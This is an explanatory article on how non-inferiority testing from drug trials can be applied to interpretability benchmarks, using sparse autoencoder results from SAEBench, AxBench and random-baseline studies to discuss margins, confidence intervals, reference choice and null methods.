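# Showing that a new interpretability method is no worse than an established one

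## What "no worse" means and how drug trials test it

Interpretability is the study of how AI models compute what they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to work on small neural networks in the 1980s and earlier. Researchers now have many interpretability methods, and they compare new ones with older ones on benchmarks, which are standard tests with numerical scores. Often the new method scores about the same as the old one but uses fewer resources, and its inventors write that it is "on par."

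A company whose new drug is easier to take than the standard treatment may want to show that it works about as well. Drug regulators have strict rules for this claim, which is called non-inferiority. It means that the new treatment is either no worse than the standard treatment or worse by less than a margin fixed in advance.

A benchmark table in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows the problem in interpretability. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One SAE in the table was trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and another on a random selection of 50 million. Higher scores are better.

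| Score | Reference, 500M tokens | New, 50M tokens | Reference minus new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretation | 0.712 | 0.715 | −0.003 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.805 | 0.797 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL causal editing | 0.641 | 0.656 | −0.015 |

The second SAE used a tenth of the data and scored almost the same, but the table alone can't show that it is no worse. Each SAE comes from a single training run, and there are no error bars and no margin. Two SAEs can also score alike and still contain different features, which is the point of the paper's subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

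### The methods and the scores

When a language model reads a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. An SAE learns to rewrite such a list *x* as a sum of a few directions *d*, each with its own strength *z*:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The SAE has thousands of directions, but its training pushes nearly all of their strengths to zero for any one token. Researchers interpret each direction as a feature, such as "text in French" or "terms of measurement".

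A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict some property of the text from a model's activations. A circuit is a small set of the model's components that together carry out one behaviour. Researchers can test a proposed circuit with activation patching, in which they run the model on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other and measure how the output changes. Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output.

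The three scores in the table are part of SAEBench, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced along with more than 200 trained SAEs.

Sparse probing measures whether single features line up with concepts people already have names for. For a concept such as positive sentiment, the benchmark picks the feature whose average strength differs most between positive and negative examples, trains a probe on that feature alone and records the probe's accuracy. Other versions use the top two or five features. Karvonen and colleagues report that the scores fall in a narrow range and barely distinguish one SAE design from another, although all the SAEs beat a probe on a raw activation channel, which scores 0.65.

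Automated interpretation measures how well a feature can be described in words. A language model writes a short description of the feature based on texts that activate it. A judge, also a language model, then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature. The score is the accuracy of those predictions.

RAVEL measures whether an edit to the features changes one fact and leaves others alone. The test copies some feature values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris", and the model then continues the text. After a clean edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French. The score averages how well the edit changes the target fact and how well it preserves the others.

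### Why a non-significant difference is not evidence of sameness

The usual significance test assumes that two methods are equally good and checks whether the data would be surprising if they were. If the data would not be surprising, the difference is called "not significant". This means only that the data have not ruled out a difference of zero, and they may not have ruled out a large difference either.

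How much this matters depends on the noise in the scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured this noise by running SAEBench's tests five times on one fixed SAE, with a new random seed each time. The standard deviation for the default version of one-feature sparse probing was 0.009, so two single runs have to differ by about 0.035 before the gap is reliable at the usual 95% level. The threshold is 0.016 for automated interpretation and 0.004 for RAVEL.

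Suppose a new SAE really is 0.03 worse on sparse probing. That is a large loss on this score, equal to the whole gap that *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found between fully trained SAEs (0.72) and SAEs with some parts held at or near random values (0.69). With noise of the size Chanin measured, comparing one run of each method would reveal a significant difference only about one time in three. Otherwise, the researcher would find "no significant difference" and might describe the new SAE as "on par" with the established one.

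A small, noisy study tends to produce a non-significant result whether or not the methods differ, so a researcher who wants that result can make it more likely by running fewer seeds. Training also adds noise. When Chanin trained four close variants of one SAE design with three seeds each, a different variant scored best with each seed on several metrics, including one-feature sparse probing. Conversely, with enough runs, a loss too small to matter becomes statistically significant and can be mistaken for an important one.

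A confidence interval is more useful here, because it gives the range of differences that remain compatible with the data. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for computing researchers, defines the 95% version by its long-run record: over many repeated experiments, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. Chanin's noise figures allow a rough interval for each row of the opening table, on the assumption that they carry over to these SAEs:

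- For automated interpretation, the reference minus the new SAE lies between −0.019 and 0.013.
- For sparse probing it lies between −0.027 and 0.043. A loss larger than the 0.03 just discussed remains possible.
- For RAVEL it lies between −0.019 and −0.011, which puts the cheaper SAE ahead by more than the noise of the test.

Even the RAVEL result covers only these two trained SAEs. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs from five seeds per setting and found standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.009 on this score. The standard deviation was 0.001 when Chanin re-ran the test on a fixed SAE. A lead of 0.015 between two single training runs is therefore weaker evidence about the two amounts of data than it looks from the interval.

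### Why settle for "no worse"

Showing "no worse" is hard, but it is often worth doing because the new method's advantage lies in something other than its score. Krishnamachari lists "same performance but cheaper" as an ordinary kind of contribution for a computing paper. For example, BeFOND, a method from Vafaii and colleagues, matched a set of public reference SAEs in sparse probing after about 6 million training tokens, where the reference SAEs had used 8 billion. If a match like that holds up, groups with small budgets can afford to train SAEs. Other advantages include speed and a smaller need for labelled examples, which people have to produce by hand.

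Drug developers reason in the same way. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011), an introduction to non-inferiority trials, mentions a new treatment to prevent tuberculosis. Investigators might accept slightly less benefit in exchange for a simpler dosing schedule or fewer side effects.

Drug developers also have an ethical reason to compare a new drug with an existing one, which doesn't apply to benchmarks. When an effective treatment for a serious illness exists, they cannot give half the patients in a trial a placebo. They have to compare the new drug with the existing one, and then argue from a small difference between the two that the new one works at all.

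### The reversed null hypothesis

American drug companies plan such trials with the help of the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), a guidance document from the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator. Its notation carries over to benchmarks without change. Let C be the true score of the reference method (the "control" in a trial) and T the true score of the new method (the "test" drug), with higher scores better. C − T is then the loss from switching to the new method. M is the margin, the largest loss that still counts as "no worse". The two hypotheses are:

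- Null hypothesis: C − T ≥ M. The new method is worse by M or more.
- Alternative hypothesis: C − T < M. The new method is worse by less than M, equal or better.

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new method is unacceptably worse, whereas an ordinary test starts from the assumption that there is no difference. In both, the researcher needs evidence to reject the starting assumption. Running too few seeds therefore no longer helps a researcher claim that the new method is no worse, because a noisy comparison doesn't provide that evidence.

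The researcher fixes M before seeing any results, then runs the comparison and computes the two-sided 95% interval for C − T. The upper end of this interval is the largest loss compatible with the data. If it is below M, the researcher concludes that the new method is non-inferior. If the true loss is exactly M, the test will wrongly lead to this conclusion about 2.5% of the time.

With a margin of 0.02, chosen here only for illustration, the cheaper SAE in the opening table would pass on automated interpretation, where the upper end is 0.013. It would fail on sparse probing, where the upper end is 0.043, even though the observed loss there was only 0.008. (Both verdicts rest on the borrowed noise figures and leave out training noise.)

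Some authors, such as Schumi and Wittes, use T − C instead and compare the lower end of the interval with a negative margin, which is the same test with the signs reversed.

Even with the reversal, some mistakes make non-inferiority easier to establish. Random noise widens the interval and makes the claim harder to establish, but a mistake that makes the two groups being compared more alike shrinks the measured difference. Schumi and Wittes imagine a trial whose randomisation went so wrong that each group ended up with half its patients on each drug. Such a trial would very probably "demonstrate" non-inferiority. A similar mistake in a benchmark would be a script that loads the reference SAE twice and so compares it with itself.

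### Superiority and equivalence

Researchers can use the same interval for C − T to test for superiority, which means that one method scores better than another by more than chance explains. The test shows superiority for the new method if the whole 95% interval lies below zero, and it needs no margin. Schumi and Wittes explain that a researcher who has first shown non-inferiority can then test for superiority on the same interval without any statistical penalty.

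An equivalence test checks whether two methods differ by less than a margin M in either direction. Statisticians usually run it as two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the new method is worse by M or more and one to rule out that it is better by M or more. If each test has a 5% error rate, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −M and M. Makers of generic drugs need to show equivalence because a copy should be neither weaker nor stronger than the original. An upper limit on improvement would be pointless for most new interpretability methods, so non-inferiority is the natural claim.

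### Reading the interval against the margin

The FDA's guidance illustrates the test with six possible results, using the largest margin allowed, which is the full effect of the reference drug.

| Case | Best estimate of C − T | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zero | Upper end well below M | Non-inferior |
| 2 | Favours the reference | Upper end above M | Non-inferiority not shown |
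| 3 | Zero | Upper end above M | Non-inferiority not shown |
| 4 | Favours the new drug | Includes zero, upper end below M | Non-inferior, superiority not shown |
| 5 | Favours the new drug | Wholly below zero | Non-inferior and superior |
| 6 | Favours the reference | Wholly between zero and M | Non-inferior, yet statistically worse |

Case 3 is the most relevant to reading benchmark tables. The two drugs have identical results, but the claim still fails because the trial was too small to rule out a serious loss. When a table shows two matching numbers without error bars, the reader can't tell whether they belong to case 1 or case 3.

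In case 6, the new drug is worse (zero is outside the interval) but still non-inferior, because the loss is smaller than the margin. Two SAE designs in Vafaii and colleagues' results could fall into this case. With about 524,000 features each, one design averaged 0.747 on RAVEL over five training seeds and the other 0.734, with standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.005. A standard calculation from those figures gives a 95% interval for the loss of roughly 0.005 to 0.021. The second design is therefore worse by more than chance explains, but someone who had fixed a margin of 0.03 in advance could still call it non-inferior.

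Someone who had chosen a margin of 0.02 would narrowly fail to show non-inferiority. The 90% interval for the same data ends just under 0.02, so the two designs would pass as equivalent under that margin even though the weaker one failed the stricter test for non-inferiority. This discrepancy arises only from the conventions of the two tests, and it shows why the researcher has to settle the claim, the margin and the confidence level before looking at the scores.

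Failing to show non-inferiority does not prove that the new method is inferior, either. In cases 2 and 3, the right conclusion may be that nobody knows yet whether it is.

### What a pass does and does not establish

The meaning of a pass depends on the margin, and the FDA's guidance distinguishes two. In terms of benchmarks:

- M1 is the whole advantage of the reference method over a null method, one whose key part is random or untrained so that it should fail. No margin may exceed M1.
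- M2 is the largest loss that is acceptable in practice. It is at most M1 and usually smaller.

If the upper end of the interval lies below M1 but above M2, the new method has been shown to have some effect, but it may still be unacceptably worse than the established one.

A pass is also meaningful only if the comparison has assay sensitivity, meaning that it could have detected a difference of a stated size if there were one. Without it, two methods could score alike because both work or because neither does. US regulations have required drug companies to address this ambiguity since 1985. Schumi and Wittes also describe a longer-term danger they call biocreep, in which treatments can decline over time as each slightly worse one becomes the reference for the next.

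FDA guidance warns that a successful non-inferiority trial will "only rarely" support the conclusion that the new drug is equivalent or similar to the reference. A trial that clears M1 shows that the new drug has some effect, not that it is as good as the reference. A company that wants to claim equivalence should justify a margin for that claim beforehand, and the guidance expects that margin to usually be smaller than M2. By this standard, "matches" and "on par" are closer to claims of equivalence than of non-inferiority. They can also mislead when they describe a whole method but rest on one score. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) describes SAEs that were comparable on a measure of how well the model still predicts text, but notably worse on RAVEL and several other SAEBench scores.

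"Non-inferiority" has a second meaning in this literature. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a theorem comparing the best reconstruction error that its new SAE and a standard type can reach. The new design contains the standard one as a special case, so its best error cannot be higher. The proof needs no data, margin or interval. It does not show how a particular trained SAE will score on sparse probing, which Yin and colleagues tested separately on eight tasks, describing the two SAEs as "on par".

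## Choosing the reference method and stating the claim

A claim such as "our method is on par with SAEs" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which SAEs, task, inputs, or language models it covers. The researcher has to specify these before choosing a margin, because a drop of 0.02 in the average score means little until it is clear what was averaged.

### Writing the claim as an average

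Let *m* be a language model, *x* an input text and *i* an intervention, which is a change the researcher makes to the model's activations. Let s_C and s_T be the scores of the reference method and the new method on one such combination. The loss is then

C − T = average over P of [s_C(m, x, i) − s_T(m, x, i)]

P is the population of models, inputs and interventions that the claim covers, with a weight for each. Tests that only read activations, such as probing, have no intervention *i*.

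A new method that loses narrowly to one P can lose badly to another. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests ways of steering a model, which means making it work a chosen concept into its answers. The simplest is prompting, which means asking for the concept in words. The paper's own method, ReFT-r1, learns one direction from labelled examples and adds it to the activations. The paper tests two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and scores steering from 0 to 2.

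| Model and layer | Prompting | ReFT-r1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.633 | 0.065 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.509 | 0.222 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.630 | 0.445 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.401 | 0.671 |

The average loss is 0.351, but a paper that tested only the first row would report 0.065.

The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of model. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a sparse autoencoder feature that picked out English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64.

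The result can also depend on how features are weighted. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an extreme SAE in which most features respond only to particular pairs of tokens, while a few uninterpretable features do nearly all the reconstruction. It would score very well on automated interpretation if every feature counted equally, but poorly if features were weighted by how often they fire.

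It is harder to say which models a result covers. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that there are no clear principles for drawing a representative sample of language models. Trott studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine random seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models. The heads appeared at similar points in training across seeds and sizes, but their positions in the network varied more. A finding may therefore carry over to other models only in part. Without evidence for a wider claim, it is safer to name the models tested.

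### Why the reference has to work

Showing that a new method is non-inferior to a reference method supports the new method only if there is already some evidence for the reference. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, warns that we usually learn little from showing that two experimental therapies are equivalent when neither has much evidence behind it. If no credible standard exists, Axelsson recommends testing the new treatment for superiority instead.

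A claim that a new method is no worse than the reference can be true but almost worthless if the reference performs poorly. In *AxBench*, for example, SAEs averaged 0.165 on steering and linear probes averaged 0.098, a loss of 0.067. With a margin of 0.1, and leaving noise aside, linear probes would count as no worse than SAEs at steering. But prompting averaged 0.894, far above both.

### SAEs against simpler methods

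Many papers use SAEs as the reference method. Three studies from 2025 tested whether this choice is justified on practical tasks, and in all three a simpler method outperformed SAEs.

Kantamneni and colleagues reasoned that a probe built on a few meaningful features should do well when training data are scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test inputs differ from the training inputs. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and ran most of their tests on Gemma-2-9B. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained on raw activations, including logistic regression, which is an ordinary linear probe.

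Their main test simulates a practitioner choosing among several classifiers. For each dataset, the researchers selected the classifier that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plentiful, balanced data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement with scarce or unbalanced data either. With mislabelled data and shifted inputs, where validation scores are a poor guide, the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage.

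*AxBench* covers both steering and concept detection. For each of the four layers in the table above, Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of SAE features. A language model wrote 144 training texts per concept, half of which contained the concept. For steering, a judge model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, one each for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating reduces it sharply.

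| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. No single method is the right reference for both detection and steering. For example, a linear probe is among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering.

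The last two rows also show that much of the SAEs' weakness at detection came from their descriptions. Choosing the feature with labelled texts raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor automatic descriptions explain at least part of the SAEs' performance.

The DeepMind team tested whether SAEs help detect harmful requests. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some of which used jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) that were absent from training. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. Probes on a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data well. Probes on about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. The team suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, but training them further on it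 closed only about half the gap. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

### Replies to the negative results

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that these probing experiments don't test what SAEs are meant to do. Even a perfect SAE, with a clean feature for every concept, might not produce probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that people care about detecting harmful intent, so a large gap on that task still counts against SAEs, although a small one would have been acceptable. A commenter on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about Kantamneni and colleagues' results, wrote that the results matter little to someone who only wants to use SAEs to discover unknown features.

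Some studies report that SAE features make good classifiers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that these studies needn't contradict those with negative results, because the two groups differ in how they combine tokens, which classifier they train and which baseline they use.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give the most direct reply on steering in *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*. They replaced the automatic feature descriptions with tags that users gave posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They then steered Gemma-2-9B with the features from the 50 best feature-tag matches. On several forums the SAEs scored "on par" with LoRA, far above their original results, though still below prompting.

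This is good evidence that *AxBench* understated what well-labelled SAE features can do, but weaker evidence that SAEs match LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on their new concepts but took LoRA's score from the original paper, which used different concepts and layers. Prompting scored clearly higher on the new concepts, possibly because the tags were simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The population of concepts also changed, from those sampled from a list to those for which the SAE had a well-matched feature.

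For now, SAEs are a reasonable reference for claims about SAE training, such as getting the same features from less data. They are a poor reference for claims about classifying or steering known concepts, where simpler methods have done better. For discovering unknown features, there may be no proven reference. In that case, Axelsson's advice is to first show superiority over a null method, such as an SAE with random parts.

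### Making the comparison fair

The reference should be the strongest method that a reader could practically use for the same purpose. For someone who wants to control a model's output, prompting is the right reference because developers train models to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen object that this training can make prompting seem an unfair baseline. Researchers who instead want to know whether a feature causally affects the output could reasonably compare the new method with other ways of editing activations, as long as they state this in the claim.

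The strongest reference method is often a simple one. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites work at Anthropic in which simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

The reference also needs as much tuning as the new method. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when the probes used only the last token, and on 19.6% when they could use every token in the text. When the researchers also gave the baseline access to every token, with a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of their apparent wins had come from comparison with a baseline that used less of the text.

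Both methods should get equal effort on the data as well as the settings. DeepMind did extra training on chat data to be fair to the SAEs, which were the new method in that comparison. In a non-inferiority comparison, the temptation is to put less effort into the reference method, because a badly tuned reference makes the new method look no worse.

Finally, the researcher should rerun the reference on the same inputs, with the same code and judge, instead of copying its score from an older paper. On the 113 probing datasets, using five features, Chanin measured an accuracy of 0.800 for a public SAE, and one group of SAEs trained by Vafaii and colleagues averaged 0.810. All of these SAEs take activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, but the 0.010 gap between the papers could reflect differences in the SAEs' training data, the preparation of the activations or the evaluation set-up, so it is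 weak evidence about which design is better. Trying several references and picking one after seeing the scores would also introduce selection bias.

### Showing that the advantage is real

The new method's advantage in compute, labels or speed is half of the claim and needs its own evidence.

Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, provide a usable definition. They audit AI models that choose among options supplied by the user and give each option a probability. In their terms, a method has an "efficiency gain" over another if it meets two conditions:

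- Its outcome is non-inferior.
- It uses less of at least one resource, and the whole 95% interval for the difference in use lies below zero.

The gain is "clean" if there is no evidence that the method uses more of another resource or makes more errors of some kind. Otherwise it is a "trade-off".

The distinction matters for SAEs, whose usual selling point is that they need no labels. In *AxBench*, the SAE that came close to a linear probe at detection used the same labelled texts to choose its feature, so it lost that advantage. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also needs labelled data.

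Avoiding labels may save little money. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each generated text, so 144 texts cost less than one cent per concept. Labels that require human experts would be far more expensive, and an SAE that avoided them could have a real advantage. The number of labels needed can also vary widely. A model that Brom and Weigang fine-tuned needed between 250 and 8,000 labels to become non-inferior to a commercial one, depending on the subject area, and on one dataset no number they tried was enough.

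A claim that the new method is more interpretable also needs evidence. By inspecting SAE features, the DeepMind team found that only the harmless prompts in their training data contained questions, which a probe could exploit. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAE features to find a flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They then found the same flaw by checking which tokens in ordinary text most strongly activated a logistic regression probe, so the SAE was convenient in that case but not necessary.

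### From "on par with SAEs" to a testable claim

Suppose researchers claim that their SAE is on par with standard SAEs when trained on a tenth of the data. The claim is about SAE training, so a standard SAE is a fair reference. The researchers should train the standard SAE themselves, with the same number of features, sparsity and tuning budget as their own.

The task needs a precise description, because "sparse probing" covers several tests. Chanin scored the same SAE on two versions, one with the default 5 datasets and one with 113. With one feature, the SAE scored 0.722 on the default set and 0.763 on the larger one. With five features, it scored higher on the default set (0.852) than on the larger one (0.800). The larger set was the most reliable test in Chanin's audit, so the example uses it with five features. The margin of 0.01 is a placeholder.

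The rewritten claim has two parts:

- **Outcome:** On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged equally over the 113 datasets and over training seeds, the new SAE's five-feature probing accuracy is less than 0.01 below that of the reference SAE.
- **Advantage:** Training the new SAE, including tuning, takes fewer GPU-hours than training the reference, and the 95% interval for the difference lies wholly below zero.

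The second part is necessary because a new method that uses a tenth of the data might not use less compute overall. It might need more computation per token or more tuning runs.

The claim can now fail. Suppose the reference score is the 0.810 from Vafaii and colleagues, with its standard deviation of 0.002 over five training seeds. A new SAE with the same spread would pass the outcome part if it averaged 0.806, because the 95% interval for the loss would run from about 0.001 to 0.007. It would fail if it averaged 0.802, because the upper end would be about 0.011.

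A pass would apply only to these 113 datasets and this layer. Showing that the new SAE is a good tool for classification would instead require a well-tuned logistic regression on the raw activations as the reference.

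## Proving that the benchmark can expose a useless method

A precise claim can pass its test and still mean little if a broken method would pass too. Chanin took a public SAE and shuffled its directions, so that every feature still fired on the right tokens but pointed in a direction that belonged to another feature. Editing a model with the shuffled SAE would therefore change the wrong things. Yet the shuffled and intact SAEs both scored 0.881 on five-feature probing over the 113 datasets, the test in the example above, and 0.790 on automated interpretation. The damage appeared only in tests that change the features and measure the effect. On RAVEL, for example, the intact SAE scored 0.697 and the shuffled one 0.290.

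Probing and automated interpretation depend only on when features fire, so the directions don't affect the scores. A researcher who compared the two SAEs on these tests alone could report non-inferiority with a tiny margin. Before drawing conclusions from a tie, the researcher needs evidence that the benchmark would have exposed a method that doesn't work.

### Assay sensitivity

The ability to expose a useless method is the assay sensitivity mentioned earlier. Under the FDA's non-inferiority guidance, a trial has assay sensitivity if the standard drug would have beaten a placebo by at least M1, had the trial included a placebo group. An older guideline, the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), defines it more broadly as the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one.

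If a trial finds a difference between two drugs, that shows it could detect one. Finding no difference doesn't show this, because two drugs look alike whether both work or neither does. Without assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish an effective drug from an ineffective one, a superiority trial fails, but a non-inferiority trial can succeed, and patients may then get a drug that does nothing.

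Effective drugs often show no effect in a particular trial. The FDA lists depression, anxiety, insomnia and pain among the conditions for which even well-run trials often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo. A company may therefore learn nothing from a non-inferiority trial for one of these conditions.

Careless work makes the problem worse. Patients who skip their pills, would have recovered anyway or have the wrong diagnosis all shrink the difference between two drugs, and crude measurement can do the same. According to the FDA's 2001 guideline, researchers have a strong reason to remove such faults when they hope to show a difference, but less reason when they hope to show none.

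A dataset so easy that every method scores near the maximum can't expose a useless method, just as a trial can't expose a useless drug if all the patients would have recovered without treatment. In one of Chanin's experiments with artificial data, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on a version of sparse probing, although some had recovered the true features much better than others.

If a trial has no placebo group, the drug company has to show that the standard drug regularly beat a placebo in earlier trials, that the new trial resembles those trials closely enough for the advantage to carry over (the constancy assumption), and that the new trial was run carefully. The FDA accepts this argument but says it can never prove assay sensitivity.

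### Adding a null method

The ethical reason for leaving out a placebo doesn't apply to a random SAE, because its low score harms nobody. Including one takes only a little computing time. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE in about 12 hours on one GPU. A completely random SAE needs almost no training, and most of the SAEBench tests that Chanin ran took 20 to 40 minutes per SAE.

The default for interpretability should therefore be a three-arm comparison, in which the researcher scores the new method, the reference method and a null method on the same inputs with the same code. The FDA's 2001 guideline recommends the same design for drugs where ethics allow it. Let N be the true score of the null method. The design allows three tests:

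1. C − N > 0: the reference beats the null method. The 95% interval for C − N has to lie wholly above zero.
2. T − N > 0: the new method beats the null method. The 95% interval for T − N has to lie wholly above zero.
3. C − T < M: the new method is non-inferior to the reference. This is the test described earlier.

Comparing the reference (C) with the null method (N) comes first because it tests the benchmark. If the reference does not beat the null method, a small difference between the reference and the new method (C − T) has no clear meaning. If the reference beats the null method but the new method does not, the benchmark works, but there is no evidence the new method does. Occasionally the new method beats the null method when the reference doesn't. The researcher can then report that the new method does something, but has no working reference to compare it with.

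The reference must beat the null method by at least the non-inferiority margin. If its advantage is only 0.02 and the margin is 0.03, the null method itself could pass as non-inferior, so no margin may exceed M1.

A positive control is the opposite of a null method: something known to be good, which should get a high score. The FDA's 2001 guideline suggests that a trial meant to show that a drug lacks a certain side effect should ordinarily include another drug that does cause it. Positive controls are harder to find in interpretability because nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers usually have to build artificial data with features they chose themselves. This is worth doing because a null method can only reveal that a benchmark is too generous, not that it gives good methods low scores.

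### Earlier checks with random weights

Interpretability researchers first used such checks on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. A map that explains what the classifier learned should change when the weights are randomized. Some methods passed this check, but the maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces crisp outlines, changed very little.

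*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2019) includes a null method that ranks pixels at random. Its test, called ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), deletes the pixels that a method ranks as most important, retrains the classifier on the damaged images and measures how much accuracy it loses. A good ranking should cause a large loss. Several widely used methods did no better than the random ranking.

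In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to SAEs by training them on language models with random weights. The features scored about as well on automated interpretation as features from trained models. A feature that fires on one particular word may still be real, because even a random model passes on information about the words in its input. But a high score on this test can't show that an SAE has found something the language model learned.

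### SAEs with frozen random parts

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model. Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE, which makes their baselines candidates for a null method. An SAE has two halves: an encoder, which computes the strengths z from the model's activations, and a decoder, which holds the directions d. The paper has three baselines:

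- **Frozen decoder:** The directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** The directions can move a little. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)
- **Frozen encoder:** The weights that decide which activations excite a feature stay random. The SAE learns only the directions and the thresholds above which features fire.

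The researchers ran their main experiments on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and repeated them on layer 19 of the same model and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens and tested several designs, which differ mainly in how they choose which features stay active. BatchTopK keeps the strongest features across a batch of tokens, while JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

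According to the abstract, the baselines "match" trained SAEs on automated interpretation (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing, measured with RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline did all of this. The figures come from whichever baseline did best on each score, as the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
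|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations, where 1 is a perfect copy. The frozen decoder came close to the trained SAE on one-feature probing but scored 0.166 lower on causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on causal editing but scored 0.062 lower on one-feature probing. The frozen encoder was clearly worse on both. On automated interpretation, the soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88, but only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7.

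Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests across both designs, all three layers and two ways of drawing the random values. The trained SAE was significantly better than the baseline in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. It was better on explained variance in all 30.

The word "match" has the same problem here as in any other paper. The researchers state no margin, and they trained only three seeds per SAE. A standard calculation from their means and standard deviations gives these 95% intervals for the trained SAE minus the best baseline:

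- For one-feature probing, from −0.025 to 0.083.
- For causal editing, from −0.110 to 0.094.

The data are compatible with no difference, but also with the trained SAE being better by 0.08 or more. Each automated interpretation score comes from a single run on 200 features. When Chanin ran a similar test with 200 features, the standard deviation between runs was 0.010, so a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily be noise.

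The paper's main conclusion is that good scores on these benchmarks don't prove that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The small gaps between random baselines and trained SAEs support this, even without an exact match. On one-feature probing, an SAE with random directions reached 0.692, so at most about 0.03 of the trained SAE's score is evidence that it learned good directions. The researchers describe the result as a criticism of the evaluations, not a final judgment against SAEs.

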